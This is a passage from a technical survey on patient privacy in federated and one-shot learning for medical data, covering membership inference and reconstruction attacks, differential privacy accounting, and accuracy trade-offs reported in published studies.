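The best evidence that repeated rounds help an attacker comes from *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an attack that compares a candidate's gradient with every hospital's update. Kanpak and colleagues report that an attacker who combines a client's updates from all rounds finds 25.3% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. With a single snapshot, they report, the attacker finds 0.18%, barely more than the 0.1% that guessing would find.

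Several rounds help an attacker because they show how the model learned a record. Suppose a server checks the model's error on two X-rays after each of four rounds. On the first X-ray, the error falls from 1.6 to 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. On the second, it is 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Both errors end at 0.2, but only the first X-ray looks like a training record, because it was hard at first and the model learned it, while the second was easy from the start. *United We Defend* (2026) reviews attacks that follow a record's error, confidence or gradient size through training, and finds that they outperform attacks that compare a record's gradient with the updates.

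One-shot training removes this history, but the attacker can make a substitute. *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration* (2023) describes an attack that needs only the finished model. The attacker trains a copy to imitate that model and tracks the copy's error on the candidate record throughout training. A second model, trained on examples whose membership the attacker knows, then uses these errors to predict whether the candidate was in the original model's training data.

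The timing of the uploads can also matter more than their number. Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021), in *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, simulated four clients training an image classifier on photographs in 100 classes for 300 rounds, with one local epoch per round. Their attacker reads one client's model in five of the rounds and records the probability each version assigns to a candidate image's correct label. A small network, trained on 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members, uses these five probabilities to predict whether the image was used in training. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

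| Rounds the attacker observed | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 64.0% |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 82.2% |
| 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 | 86.4% |
| 100, 150, 200, 250, 300 | 89.5% |

The attacker had five snapshots in every row, but the later ones came from models that had overfitted more. By the end, the model classified 99% of its training photographs correctly but only 36% of new ones. The later snapshots were also further apart, which may explain part of the increase, but an attacker who saw only the last ten rounds still reached 87.9%. On shopping records, where the model overfitted much less, raising the number of snapshots from five to 30 improved the attack only from 60.1% to 62.3%.

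This is a problem for one-shot training because each hospital uploads only once, at the end of local training, when overfitting is greatest. FedMIA can also work well with one round when patient groups are small, as it did in Raggio and colleagues' MRI-to-CT federation.

### What a finished model gives away

Long local training protects patients against one kind of attack, gradient matching. This attack already fails after a few local epochs with ordinary batches, so if a hospital trains for 50 epochs before uploading, the server has very little chance of using it to rebuild an X-ray.

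A single round does not necessarily leak less about membership. In FedAvg, each hospital begins every round from a model that also reflects the other hospitals' patients, and trains it for only a few epochs. Averaging then dilutes what the model retains about any one hospital's patients. In one-shot training, the hospital trains alone until its model fits its own patients well, and the server receives that model undiluted. Kanpak and colleagues argue that a single exchange leaves attackers with only the weaker attacks that work on a final model, because that model is an average and generalises beyond any one record. This holds for the merged model but not for the separate models that the server holds in an ensemble scheme.

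The size of the message matters too, as Kanpak and colleagues' own tests show. Ten clients started from the same large pretrained network, and each trained an adapter (a small set of extra weights inside the network) and a new last layer. The researchers then ran a strong membership attack separately on two possible outputs of the same single round, the full merged model with adapters and last layer, and the merged last layer alone.

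Attacks on the full model had an AUC of 0.579 on bank customers' questions in 77 classes and 0.690 on photographs in 100 classes. On the photographs, they found 7.2–8.5% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Attacks on the last layer alone had average AUCs between 0.49 and 0.53 on three text tasks, including the bank questions, which is no better than guessing. Both cases used one round, so the difference comes from what the clients shared.

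Kanpak and colleagues also tried adapting the division that recovers a record from one layer's gradients. If only one client has records of a class, dividing the change in that class's weights by the change in its bias gives a weighted average of that client's features. After 200 training steps, this average had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the closest example of its class, compared with 0.03 for a random direction. Examples of other classes matched almost as well. The average reflected the general kind of data the client held but did not identify a class or a record.

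A small message can still expose people when it summarizes only a few records. In *Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning with Server-Side Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2026), each client uploads the direction in which its records' features point and a score for how tightly they cluster. The paper tested two versions, FedDoG and FedDoG-C, with between two and 32 images per class. The attack AUC on FedDoG stayed between 0.499 and 0.528. On FedDoG-C it was 0.761 with two images per class and fell to 0.535 with 32. A hospital with two cases of a rare disease could therefore expose those patients with a single FedDoG-C upload.

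### One query from a dishonest server

A malicious server may need only one exchange to test whether a hospital has a particular scan. *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which the server hides a small detector in the model it sends out. The server needs the scan and the hospital's training settings, but no other data.

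The server first runs the candidate through the model's early layers and takes the four largest features, η₁ to η₄. It then sets the later weights so that they compute

b = ReLU(τ − |a₁ − η₁| − |a₂ − η₂| − |a₃ − η₃| − |a₄ − η₄|)

Here a₁ to a₄ are the same four features of whichever record the hospital is training on, and τ = 0.001 is a small tolerance. The network can compute absolute values because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

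Suppose the candidate's features are 3.1, 2.8, 2.5 and 2.2, and another patient's are 3.0, 2.9, 2.1 and 2.4. The absolute differences add up to 0.8, far more than τ, which starts at 0.001, so b is zero. A small change in τ would leave b at zero, so the gradient for τ is also zero, and training on this patient doesn't change τ. If the hospital has the candidate's scan, the differences are zero, b is 0.001, and training changes τ. The server can therefore tell whether the hospital has the scan just by checking whether τ is still 0.001 in the returned model.

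Pichler and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, everyday photographs and faces. They ran it 400 times in each setting, with the candidate in the client's data half of the time. The clients had between 32 and 8,192 records and trained for up to four epochs. The attack made no mistakes. It needed all four features to achieve this. Among the digits, a version with one feature wrongly flagged 88% of non-members, and a version with two flagged 1%. In earlier trials the attack had occasionally seemed to fail because the image collections contained exact or near-exact duplicates, so the client did have a copy of the "non-member".

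A dishonest server can therefore run this test even in one-shot training, provided that the hospitals start from a model the server supplies. But the attack disrupts training more when there is only one round. Pichler and colleagues call the damage to the federation negligible because the server wastes just one round, but one-shot training has no other round. The attacked hospital would return a useless model, although in an ensemble the server could quietly leave that model out.

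One-shot training also makes the attack easier to prevent. An ensemble's members don't need to start from the same weights, so each hospital can initialize its own model and take nothing from the server. If a scheme needs a common starting point, the hospitals can download the same public model and compare their copies. In a multi-round run, the server sends every hospital a new model each round, and no hospital can tell from the weights alone whether they are an honest average.

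### Secure aggregation with a single sum

When hospitals use secure aggregation over many rounds, the server can still learn something by comparing the sums from different rounds, especially if hospitals join or leave in between. One-shot training produces only one sum, so the server has nothing to compare it with. But most one-shot methods don't have this advantage, because they need each hospital's model separately.

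Secure aggregation fits one-shot training only if the server can merge the uploads by adding them up. Averaging finished models is usually risky, but it works much better if every hospital fine-tunes the same pretrained model for a short time. Kanpak and colleagues rely on this. In their scheme, each client sends the change in its last layer, and the server weights each class's row by the number of records behind it:

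merged change for a class = Σₖ nₖ Δₖ / Σₖ nₖ

Here nₖ is hospital k's number of cases and Δₖ is its change. If hospital A changed a tuberculosis weight by 0.1 from 10 cases and hospital C changed it by 0.5 from 2,400 cases, the merged change is (10 × 0.1 + 2,400 × 0.5)/2,410, or about 0.498. Hospital A's model learned little about tuberculosis and has almost no influence on the merged change.

Both the top and the bottom of this fraction are sums, so the server doesn't need any individual hospital's figures. But the totals can still reveal a hospital's figures. If three hospitals have 2,500 cases of tuberculosis in total, and B and C share their counts of 90 and 2,400, they learn that A has 10. They can also subtract their own changes from the merged model to find A's. Kanpak and colleagues therefore never decrypt the totals or the merged layer. The clients encrypt their uploads under a key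 that no single party holds, the server calculates with the encrypted numbers, and the clients jointly decrypt only the predicted label for each new case.

This protection makes predictions slow. Merging takes about four seconds with ten clients, but one prediction takes 443 seconds on a single processor core with four classes and 1,713 seconds with 100 classes. Kanpak and colleagues estimate that a graphics processor would cut this to between 56 and 255 seconds. They prove that such a scheme needs an honest server, because clients can't tell whether the encrypted number they help to decrypt is a prediction or a piece of the model. The settings they timed also don't meet a condition of their security proof.

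A federation that decrypts the merged model avoids the delay but exposes the model to membership tests, because encryption hides the uploads without changing what the finished model has learned. *FedAUXfdp* (2022) makes this point about secure computation and homomorphic encryption, and instead uses differential privacy, with one noisy contribution per client. Kanpak and colleagues report that the noise reduced its accuracy on photographs in ten classes by 0.6 percentage points at ε = 1, 2.9 points at ε = 0.5 and 41.3 points at ε = 0.1.

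### The privacy cost of one message and of a hundred

Differential privacy allows an exact comparison between one noisy upload and many. The calculation is easiest with a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which measures the privacy cost by a number ρ. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and every α > 1, the Rényi divergence of order α between the two distributions of outputs is at most ρα. The Rényi divergence measures how easily an observer could tell the two distributions apart. Three rules are enough here:

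- Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a message that one patient can change by at most Δ costs ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).
- The costs of several messages add up.
- A total cost of ρ implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Suppose a hospital adds noise with standard deviation σ = 5Δ, where Δ is the most one patient can change the upload. One upload then has a privacy loss of ρ = 1/50 = 0.02. With δ = 0.00001, ln(1/δ) is 11.5.

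| Noisy uploads | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 11.6 |

An ε of 0.98 is still a meaningful guarantee, but at 11.6 it is practically worthless.

If a patient's record shifts all 100 uploads in the same way, an attacker can average them, which keeps the shift and cuts the noise from 5Δ to 0.5Δ. A single upload with noise of 0.5Δ has ρ = 2, the same as the formula gives for the 100 uploads together. To keep ε at 0.98 over 100 rounds, the hospital would have to raise the noise in every upload tenfold, to 50Δ.

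This supports the case for a single round, but only if the hospital can add noise to the finished upload. For a neural network, it usually can't, because nobody has a useful bound on how far one patient's record can move the weights during training. FedLPA's stated ε had this weakness. Hospitals therefore tend to use DP-SGD, which limits the size of each patient's gradient and adds noise at every training step. The privacy loss then depends on how many noisy steps use a patient's record, whether or not the hospital uploads between steps.

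Suppose hospital C divides its 6,000 X-rays into batches of 50 in every epoch and adds noise of 5Δ to each step. Each X-ray contributes to one step per epoch, so an epoch costs ρ = 0.02. Training for 50 epochs costs ρ = 1, which gives ε = 7.8. The cost is the same if the hospital uploads once after 50 epochs or five times after ten epochs each. A run of 100 rounds with five local epochs would cost far more, ε = 31.5, but only because it has 500 epochs. (If the hospital draws its batches at random and keeps the draw secret, the cost falls, but this helps both kinds of training.)

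One-shot schemes gain more when their message is a simple statistic, because the hospital then knows the maximum effect of one patient. Suppose a hospital scales each patient's feature vector to length 1 and sends the sum for each diagnosis. Adding one patient changes one sum by at most 1, so noise with standard deviation 5 in each entry gives a privacy loss of ρ = 0.02, incurred only once. For 2,400 pneumonia patients, the noise in the average is about 0.002 per entry. A typical entry in a list of 512 features is about 0.04, so the average remains useful. For three patients with a rare disease, the noise is about 1.7 per entry and hides their average.

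### Hiding the training steps

The DP-SGD calculation assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step. In one-shot training the server sees only the final model, which researchers call the hidden-state setting. Whether hiding the first 599 of 600 steps lowers the leakage depends on the shape of the training problem.

Take a model with a single weight. Each step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards a value computed from the patients' records and then adds noise of 5Δ, where Δ is the most that one patient can change the step. The next step shrinks whatever came before to nine tenths, so after many steps the patient's total effect is

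Δ + 0.9Δ + 0.81Δ + … = 10Δ

The old noise shrinks as well. The variance of the total noise is 25Δ² × (1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …), or about 132Δ², so its standard deviation is 11.5Δ. Releasing only the final weight therefore gives ρ = 10²/(2 × 132) = 0.38, or ε = 4.6, whether the hospital took 100 steps or 600. If the attacker could see every step, ε would be 11.6 after 100 steps and 35.5 after 600.

Without the pull that shrinks earlier steps, each step adds the patient's contribution and the noise. After 100 steps, the patient's effect is 100Δ and the noise has standard deviation 50Δ. The privacy loss is ρ = 100²/(2 × 50²) = 2, the same as if the attacker had seen every step, so hiding the steps gives no extra privacy.

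Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that privacy leakage stops growing after a certain number of steps if the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped) and the weights stay within a fixed region. Neural networks have non-convex loss functions, and Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed non-convex examples for which the final model leaks as much as all the steps together. So a hospital that trains a neural network can't claim a smaller ε just because it uploads once.

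Researchers also audit these guarantees by running the strongest attack they can and calculating the smallest ε consistent with its success. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) let the attacker choose the target record's gradients in advance. When the target took part in every step, attacking only the final model succeeded as well as the full guarantee allows, so hiding the steps gave no protection. When the target took part in only some steps, the audited leakage was generally below the guaranteed limit, which suggests that hiding the steps may help. X-rays in ordinary batches are also used in only some steps, and a real patient's gradients are not chosen to be easy to detect. Actual leakage is therefore probably below the guaranteed limit, but hospitals cannot rely on this because no theorem yet proves it.

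### One round and many rounds under the same attack

Few studies have run the same kind of attack on one-shot and multi-round training. *Sharing Models or Coresets* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) comes closest. A coreset is a small set of representative records on which the server can train a model. Each client groups its records by k-means and sends the group centres and some randomly chosen real records. The clients first send a few numbers that help the server choose the coreset sizes, so the scheme takes slightly more than one round.

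Two clients each held half of the training data, which was either 3,000 people's location check-ins or 30,000 people's shopping records. The attacker could read every message and already knew whether some of the people were in the training data. To attack federated learning, it used gradients, outputs and errors from five rounds spread across training. To attack the coreset method, it used the distance from a person's record to every centre. Lu and colleagues compared the two methods at similar model accuracy. Random guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

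| Data | Model accuracy | Attack on multi-round training | Attack on the coreset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check-ins | about 65% | 57.4% (33 rounds) | 55% |
| Location check-ins | 70% | 73.8% (100 rounds) | 100% |
| Shopping records | about 79% | 59.8% (30 rounds) | 51% |
| Shopping records | 83.4% | 72.0% (100 rounds) | 100% |

The single upload leaks less if the users accept a slightly worse model, but the best model requires a coreset as large as the dataset, which means uploading everyone's records. In the multi-round results, the attack's success rose from about 58% to about 73% as the number of rounds tripled, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra uploads from that of the extra fitting.

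The lower figures for the coreset understate the leakage because they leave out the people whose real records the clients sent openly, 5,000 of the 30,000 in the shopping data. Lu and colleagues also tried coresets made only of centres. The attack was then right 54.4% of the time on the check-ins and 51.9% on the shopping records, compared with 57.4% and 55.4% for multi-round training. But these coresets had one centre for every two people, so some people were almost certainly alone in their group, and the centre of such a group is that person's record. The data consist of yes-or-no answers, so a centre containing only zeros and ones would be easy to spot. A simple search for such centres would probably have found more members than the neural network did.

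Other comparisons cover only part of what the server receives. The FedBiP and FedLPA papers compared their schemes with FedAvg, but their attacks left out FedBiP's latents and FedLPA's extra matrices. The tests on FedDoG attacked the uploads themselves but had no multi-round run for comparison.

A fair test would train the same network on the same hospitals' data in one round and in many, stop both at the same accuracy, and give the attacker everything the server sees in each case. It would also vary the number of local epochs separately from the number of rounds. None of these studies does this, and none of the direct comparisons uses patients' records.

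## Privacy against accuracy on medical data

Differential privacy is the only protection available to hospitals that limits what any attacker could learn about a patient, but the noise it needs makes models less accurate. The loss is often a few percentage points on very large collections of medical images, but on small ones the noise can ruin the model. Secure aggregation and smaller messages reduce accuracy less, but they don't provide the same guarantee.

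### Why noise costs more in medicine

Most medical AI systems approved by the US Food and Drug Administration were trained on fewer than 1,000 records, according to *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023). In DP-SGD, the noise needed for a given ε grows with the number of training steps and with the share of the dataset in each batch. A small dataset usually needs more epochs, and a batch of ordinary size is a larger share of it. *Private, fair and accurate* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2023) trained models on 153,502 chest X-rays and on a much smaller set of abdominal CT scans. The chance of an image being in a given batch was 0.08% for the X-rays and 31% for the CT scans.

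Differential privacy makes rare diseases harder to learn in two ways. DP-SGD caps the size of each record's gradient, which weakens the influence of the few records that show the disease. The definition of differential privacy also limits what any private method can learn from a handful of patients. Suppose three patients in a federation have a certain lung disease, and training without them has a 1% chance of producing a model that recognises it. With ε = 1 per patient, adding all three can raise that chance by a factor of at most e³, or about 20 (leaving δ aside), to about 20%. With ten patients the factor is about 22,000, so the bound no longer restricts the result, although the noise may still hide their contribution.

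Records with more measurements need more patients, as Faes and colleagues found with gene activity. Their data has 16,500 measurements per donor, and the theory they cite requires the number of donors to grow roughly in proportion to that figure. They tried the noisy power method, which finds principal vectors by repeated multiplication and adds noise at each step. With a few hundred donors at most, it failed to recover the gene programme at any meaningful ε. Restricting the search to a published set of genes seemed to solve the problem, but only because the programme was already public.

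Faes and colleagues conclude that protecting individual donors with differential privacy is not feasible with about 100 donors and becomes realistic only from about 1,000, a cohort size they did not test. If the number of donors needed is proportional to the number of measurements, 1,000 may still be too few for 16,500 measurements, in which case a consortium would have to study fewer genes or cell types.

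### Hiding one hospital among five

Client-level differential privacy hides whether a whole hospital took part. With five hospitals, the trained model must therefore look nearly the same if any one of them is left out. Suppose only one of the five treats tuberculosis, and training on the other four alone would have a 1% chance of producing a model that recognises it. At ε = 1, including the fifth hospital can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. This limit follows from the privacy guarantee itself, so no method of adding noise can avoid it.

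The noise is also too large for simpler tasks. If five hospitals each hold a number between 0 and 1 and want the average, one hospital can change the sum by 1. Laplace noise for ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.41 on the sum and 0.28 on the average. A true average of 0.30 could easily come out as 0.02 or 0.58. With 1,000 phones instead of five hospitals, the standard deviation on the average would be about 0.0014.

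Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used a neural network with 4.9 million weights. If each hospital scales its update to length 1, a typical entry is about 0.00045. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the sum gives ε = 0.98 for a single release. Averaged over five hospitals, the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of 1, about 2,200 times the size of a typical entry. Training for 100 rounds doesn't help, because each round needs more noise to keep the same privacy guarantee, which cancels the benefit of averaging over the rounds.

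Hospitals therefore protect individual records instead. If each of the five hospitals adds enough noise to protect its own patients from the server, the combined noise has a standard deviation √5, or about 2.2, times what would be required if the server saw only the sum. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum, so each hospital can add less noise.

### Accuracy of models trained with noise

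Ziller et al. and Tayebi Arasteh et al. measured the loss in accuracy on pooled images, which avoids the extra noise of a federation. The classification scores below are either the AUC for diagnosis or Matthews' correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 100% for perfect predictions. For outlining an organ or tumour, the table gives the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the radiologist's.

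| Task | Images in the dataset | Score | No noise | ε = 8 or just under | ε = 1 or near it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 findings on CT, MRI and ultrasound | Over 1.3 million | MCC | 71.8% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Eight findings on chest X-rays | 193,311 | AUC | 89.7% | 87.4% | 83.1% (ε = 0.29) |
| Pancreatic cancer on CT | 1,625 | AUC | Almost perfect | No significant loss | 95.6% |
| Skin lesions needing immediate treatment | 10,015 | MCC | 51.7% | 37.5% | 15.6% |
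| Outline of the liver on CT | 131 | Dice | 91.6% | 74.7% | 42.8% |
| Outline of liver tumours on CT | 131 | Dice | 28.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

Dataset size explains much, but not all, of the pattern. The pancreatic cancer model kept most of its accuracy with far fewer images than the skin lesion model, probably because its task was easy. The last two rows come from the same scans. With noise, the model could still find the liver, a large organ, but not the tumours, which fill only a tiny part of each scan.

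Pretraining on related public data also helps explain the good chest X-ray results. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues started from a network trained on 210,652 chest X-rays from another collection, whereas Ziller and colleagues trained all their models from scratch. Pretraining made little difference without noise, but with noise it improved accuracy, mostly for under-represented groups.

The chest X-ray guarantee is also weaker than it looks because it applies to each image rather than each patient. The 193,311 X-rays came from 45,016 patients, about four each. For a patient with four images, ε = 7.89 becomes about 32, but ε = 0.29 becomes about 1.2, which is still a strong guarantee. Ziller and colleagues' largest dataset has the same problem, and nobody can correct for it because the dataset doesn't record which images belong to the same patient.

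Noise hurt some diagnoses and patients more than others. At ε = 7.89, the AUC fell by 3.8 percentage points for congestion and by 1.6 for fluid around the right lung. The loss tended to be greater for findings that were hard to diagnose even without noise, and had almost no correlation with the number of examples. This is reassuring about uncommon findings in a very large dataset, but it is weak evidence about a disease with three cases.

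On the chest X-rays, results were already less accurate for older patients without noise, and adding noise did not noticeably widen the gap. Results were most accurate for patients under 30, although they were the smallest group, and their relative advantage grew as the noise increased. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that young patients' X-rays are easier to read. On the smaller pancreas dataset, the model was less accurate for women than for men at every level of privacy, including none, and a disadvantage for older patients appeared at ε = 1.06 and below.

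### Noise in a federation

PriMIA, a framework by Kaissis and colleagues, combines federated training with differential privacy and secure aggregation. According to Nazir and Kaleem, it classified children's pneumonia X-rays about as well as federated training without these protections. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, some of whom worked on PriMIA, point out that its task of telling normal X-rays from bacterial and viral pneumonia was coarse.

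Zheng and colleagues compared PriMIA and another method, MSDP, with their own sensitivity-aware scheme, in which each hospital first attacks its own images. The hospital gives every image a score Rᵢ, its share of the total SSIM of the reconstructions, and then divides the privacy budget so that images with higher scores get less of it and therefore more noise:

εᵢ = ε · exp(−αRᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−αRⱼ)

Ten simulated clients trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays, with a batch size of one.

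| ε | Accuracy of the two earlier methods | Accuracy of the sensitivity-aware scheme | SSIM of reconstructions, earlier methods | SSIM, sensitivity-aware scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 and 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.08 and 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.56 and 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.86 and 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.54 and 0.53 | 0.47 |

The new scheme was better on both measures at every ε, but it still leaves hospitals with a poor trade-off between privacy and accuracy. At ε = 10, where the model is useful, the average SSIM of 0.47 is not far below the 0.5 to 0.6 that the same attack mostly reached without noise. At ε = 1, the attack fails, but the model is no longer useful. The trade-off was less severe with a batch size of 32. At an accuracy of 0.8, the SSIM then stayed below 0.15 for the new scheme and exceeded 0.25 for PriMIA.

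The stated ε is also somewhat doubtful. The scores depend on the patients' images, so the amount of noise reveals information about them, but the privacy proof treats the scores as given. The scores of a hospital's images also add up to 1. With 1,000 images, each score is about 0.001, so the budgets are almost equal unless α is very large.

### Can a very weak guarantee be enough?

Ziller and colleagues argue that hospitals should worry less about the formal value of ε and more about what an attacker could realistically do. They considered three attackers. One already has the patient's image and full control over training. Another lacks the image but has a tool that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and only has to decide whether the result is genuine. For these two they calculated an upper limit on the share of images the attacker could recover. The third is a malicious server that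 chooses the network and sets the batch size to one, much like the server in MediLeak, and they ran this attack. They counted an image as recovered if its SSIM exceeded 0.8. These are the results for skin lesions:

| ε | MCC of the model | Limit if the attacker has the image | Limit if the attacker lacks it | Recovered by the malicious server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
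| 8 | 37.5% | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 20 | 42.8% | 22.30% | 0.78% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No noise | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 1 billion, the formal privacy guarantee is worthless, yet the attack recovered nothing and the model was as accurate as one trained without noise. The results were the same on liver scans. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

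A rough calculation shows why so little noise can stop the attack. Suppose a hospital scales the gradient of one X-ray to length 1, and the server has made all of it fall on one neuron with 50,176 weights, one per pixel. A typical entry is then 0.0045. For the skin lesions, the noise at ε = 1 billion had a standard deviation of 0.02, more than four times as large, so it would hide the image.

The same noise does not protect against a membership test. A server that already has the X-ray can compute its gradient, multiply it entry by entry with the noisy gradient and add up the products. If the X-ray was in the batch, the expected total is 1, which is 50 times the standard deviation of the noise in the total (0.02).

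Ziller and colleagues accept this gap. They consider membership inference of little practical relevance, because an attacker who already has the image has little left to learn, but they recommend a smaller ε where membership itself needs protection. This exception includes any federation that studies patients with a single disease.

Even the protection against reconstruction is unproven at these values of ε. Averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels would cut the noise in the example from 0.02 to about 0.003, so a coarse thumbnail of the X-ray might survive, which the test would not have counted as a recovery. Ziller and colleagues warn that later attacks could come closer to the theoretical limits and that their results do not justify arbitrarily large privacy budgets.

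Weak noise also helps in fewer cases than a drop from 100% to 0% suggests. With a realistic batch of 3,328 images from the largest dataset, the server recovered fewer than 5% of them even without noise. Weak noise mainly protects hospitals that train whatever model the server sends, and only if the hospitals add the noise themselves. It barely reduces accuracy, but it requires more computation and rules out batch normalisation, because DP-SGD has to handle each record's gradient separately.

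### One-shot training on medical images

Papers on one-shot training in medicine report accuracy in detail but test privacy lightly or not at all. *Efficient one-shot federated learning on medical data using knowledge distillation* (Kang, Chikontwe and colleagues, 2025) addresses hospitals that keep images on isolated servers, where staff might have to carry each model out by hand. Five clients each upload a finished model. The server uses these models to turn random noise into synthetic medical images, as in FedBiCross, but it also keeps the half-finished images. It then trains one model to match the clients' predictions on all of these images, from noise to near-realistic pictures. A faster version makes the synthetic images once and blends them with artificial patterns.

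Kang and colleagues compared both versions with FedAvg. The last column shows the better of the two.

| Images | FedAvg, 100 rounds | FedAvg, one round | Kang and colleagues, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 93.5% | 13.7% | 88.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 88.2% | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| Retinas | 49.0% | 35.6% | 41.3% |
| Skin lesions | 62.9% | 38.1% | 51.2% |
| Skin lesions, a different imaging system at each client | 57.2% | 18.1% | 27.0% |
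| Blood cells, uneven labels (α = 0.3) | 87.5% | 16.9% | 46.6% |
| Small skin images, uneven labels (α = 0.3) | 69.9% | 11.0% | 17.0% |

When clients are similar, one round of training can come within a few percentage points of the accuracy of 100 rounds. When hospitals differ in their equipment or mix of diagnoses, the loss in accuracy can be very large, but not always. On tissue slides with uneven labels, the one-shot method beat FedAvg by almost two points. Increasing the number of clients from five to 20 lowered the faster version's accuracy on blood cells from 87.3% to 79.1%, and a second round raised it to 86.2%.

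A few training rounds may suit hospitals better than one. After five rounds, the method did better than FedAvg did after 100 on every dataset except the retinas and the skin lesions from different imaging systems. It caught up on the skin lesions after 12 rounds.

Kang and colleagues cite a lower risk of attack as a reason to train in one round, but they didn't run any attacks. In their scheme, each hospital sends the server its whole model, along with its batch normalisation averages. The method extracts images from these and works better when the images look more like real ones.

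### The rectified-flow method and its privacy test

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New One-Shot Federated Learning Framework for Medical Imaging Classification*, replace the server's image synthesis with a generator trained at each hospital. To protect patients, the generator learns features instead of images:

1. Each hospital trains a small feature extractor, a single convolutional layer followed by the tanh function, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1.
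2. It trains a classifier on the features.
3. It trains a rectified-flow model, which learns to turn random noise into features by moving along straight lines. For features z₀ and noise z₁, the point at time t is (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁, and the model learns the direction z₁ − z₀.
4. It uploads the flow model and the classifier.
5. The server generates synthetic features, averages the classifiers into a teacher, and trains the final model to match both the teacher's predictions and the values in one of its inner layers.

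In tests with three clients, Ma, Zhang and colleagues ran the multi-round methods for 100 rounds.

| Images | Rectified flow, one round | FedAvg | FedProx | FedNova | MOON | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours on MRI | 60.15% | 36.95% | 36.89% | 30.21% | 22.52% | 75.64% |
| Tuberculosis on chest X-rays | 86.32% | 54.88% | 49.88% | 50.12% | 50.12% | 86.11% |
| Skin lesions | 70.01% | 55.08% | 68.24% | 68.26% | 68.26% | 73.43% |

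The abstract reports an improvement of up to 21.73% over multi-round training, while the results table implies gains of 23.2, 31.4 and 1.75 percentage points over the best multi-round method on the three datasets.

The larger gains are hard to trust because the multi-round methods seem to have failed. On the two-class tuberculosis task, FedNova and MOON both scored exactly 50.12%, and FedProx scored 49.88%. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if each model put every X-ray in a single class. The identical scores on skin lesions suggest the same failure. The comparison with training on pooled data is more informative. One-shot training matched it on tuberculosis, came within 3.4 points on skin lesions and fell 15.5 points short on brain tumours.

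The privacy test asks whether the generator has memorised its training images. Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained a decoder to turn synthetic features back into images and measured the distance between each generated image a and an original b, both with d pixels:

distance = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

An original counted as memorised if a generated image came within 0.1 of it. The reported distances for the three hospitals and three datasets range from 0.26 to 0.77, so the method passed. A generator trained directly on images also passed, with distances from 0.25 to 0.63. Using features gave clearly larger distances on the tuberculosis X-rays, but on one hospital's skin lesions the difference was small (0.2559 with features, 0.2534 with images).

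A poor decoder would also make the images less like the originals, so a larger distance does not necessarily mean better privacy. The paper gives one distance per hospital, and if this is an average, it could hide a single patient's scan that the generator had copied. The test also does not measure membership leakage, meaning whether an attacker could tell that a patient's scan was in the training data. Ma, Zhang and colleagues did not attack the flow model or the classifier, both of which the server holds.

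Their theoretical argument has a similar weakness. They reason correctly that features contain less information about an image than the image itself does. But they also claim that the rival method's image generator would reproduce its training images almost perfectly, which assumes that it has memorised them all. They also describe the feature extractor as irreversible, although their own decoder turns features back into images.

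### Cheaper protections

Secure aggregation barely reduces accuracy, since the server gets the same sum it would have computed anyway. It sharply weakened the membership attacks on Raggio and colleagues' MRI-to-CT federation and on Faes and colleagues' gene programmes. However, it cannot be used with ensembles of separate models or with clustering that compares individual hospitals' messages.

Hospitals can also reduce leakage by sending less information. In federated co-training, which Abourayya and colleagues propose in *Little is Enough* (2023), each hospital uses its own model to label the same set of public images. It sends the server only the final answers, called hard labels, not the probabilities. The server takes a majority vote on each image and returns the result, and the hospitals add the newly labelled images to their training data. This repeats over several rounds. If three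 of five hospitals label a public X-ray as tuberculosis, all five then train on it as a case of tuberculosis.

Michael Kamp, who worked on the method, reports in the Lamarr Institute's *Little Is Enough* that with five clients that had similar data, its accuracy on pneumonia X-rays and brain MRI scans was comparable to FedAvg's, and membership attacks did little better than guessing. Noise also lowers accuracy less than it does when the server averages weights. Kamp attributes this to the voting, since noise affects the result only if it changes the majority. If four of five hospitals vote for tuberculosis and noise flips one vote, tuberculosis still wins three to two.

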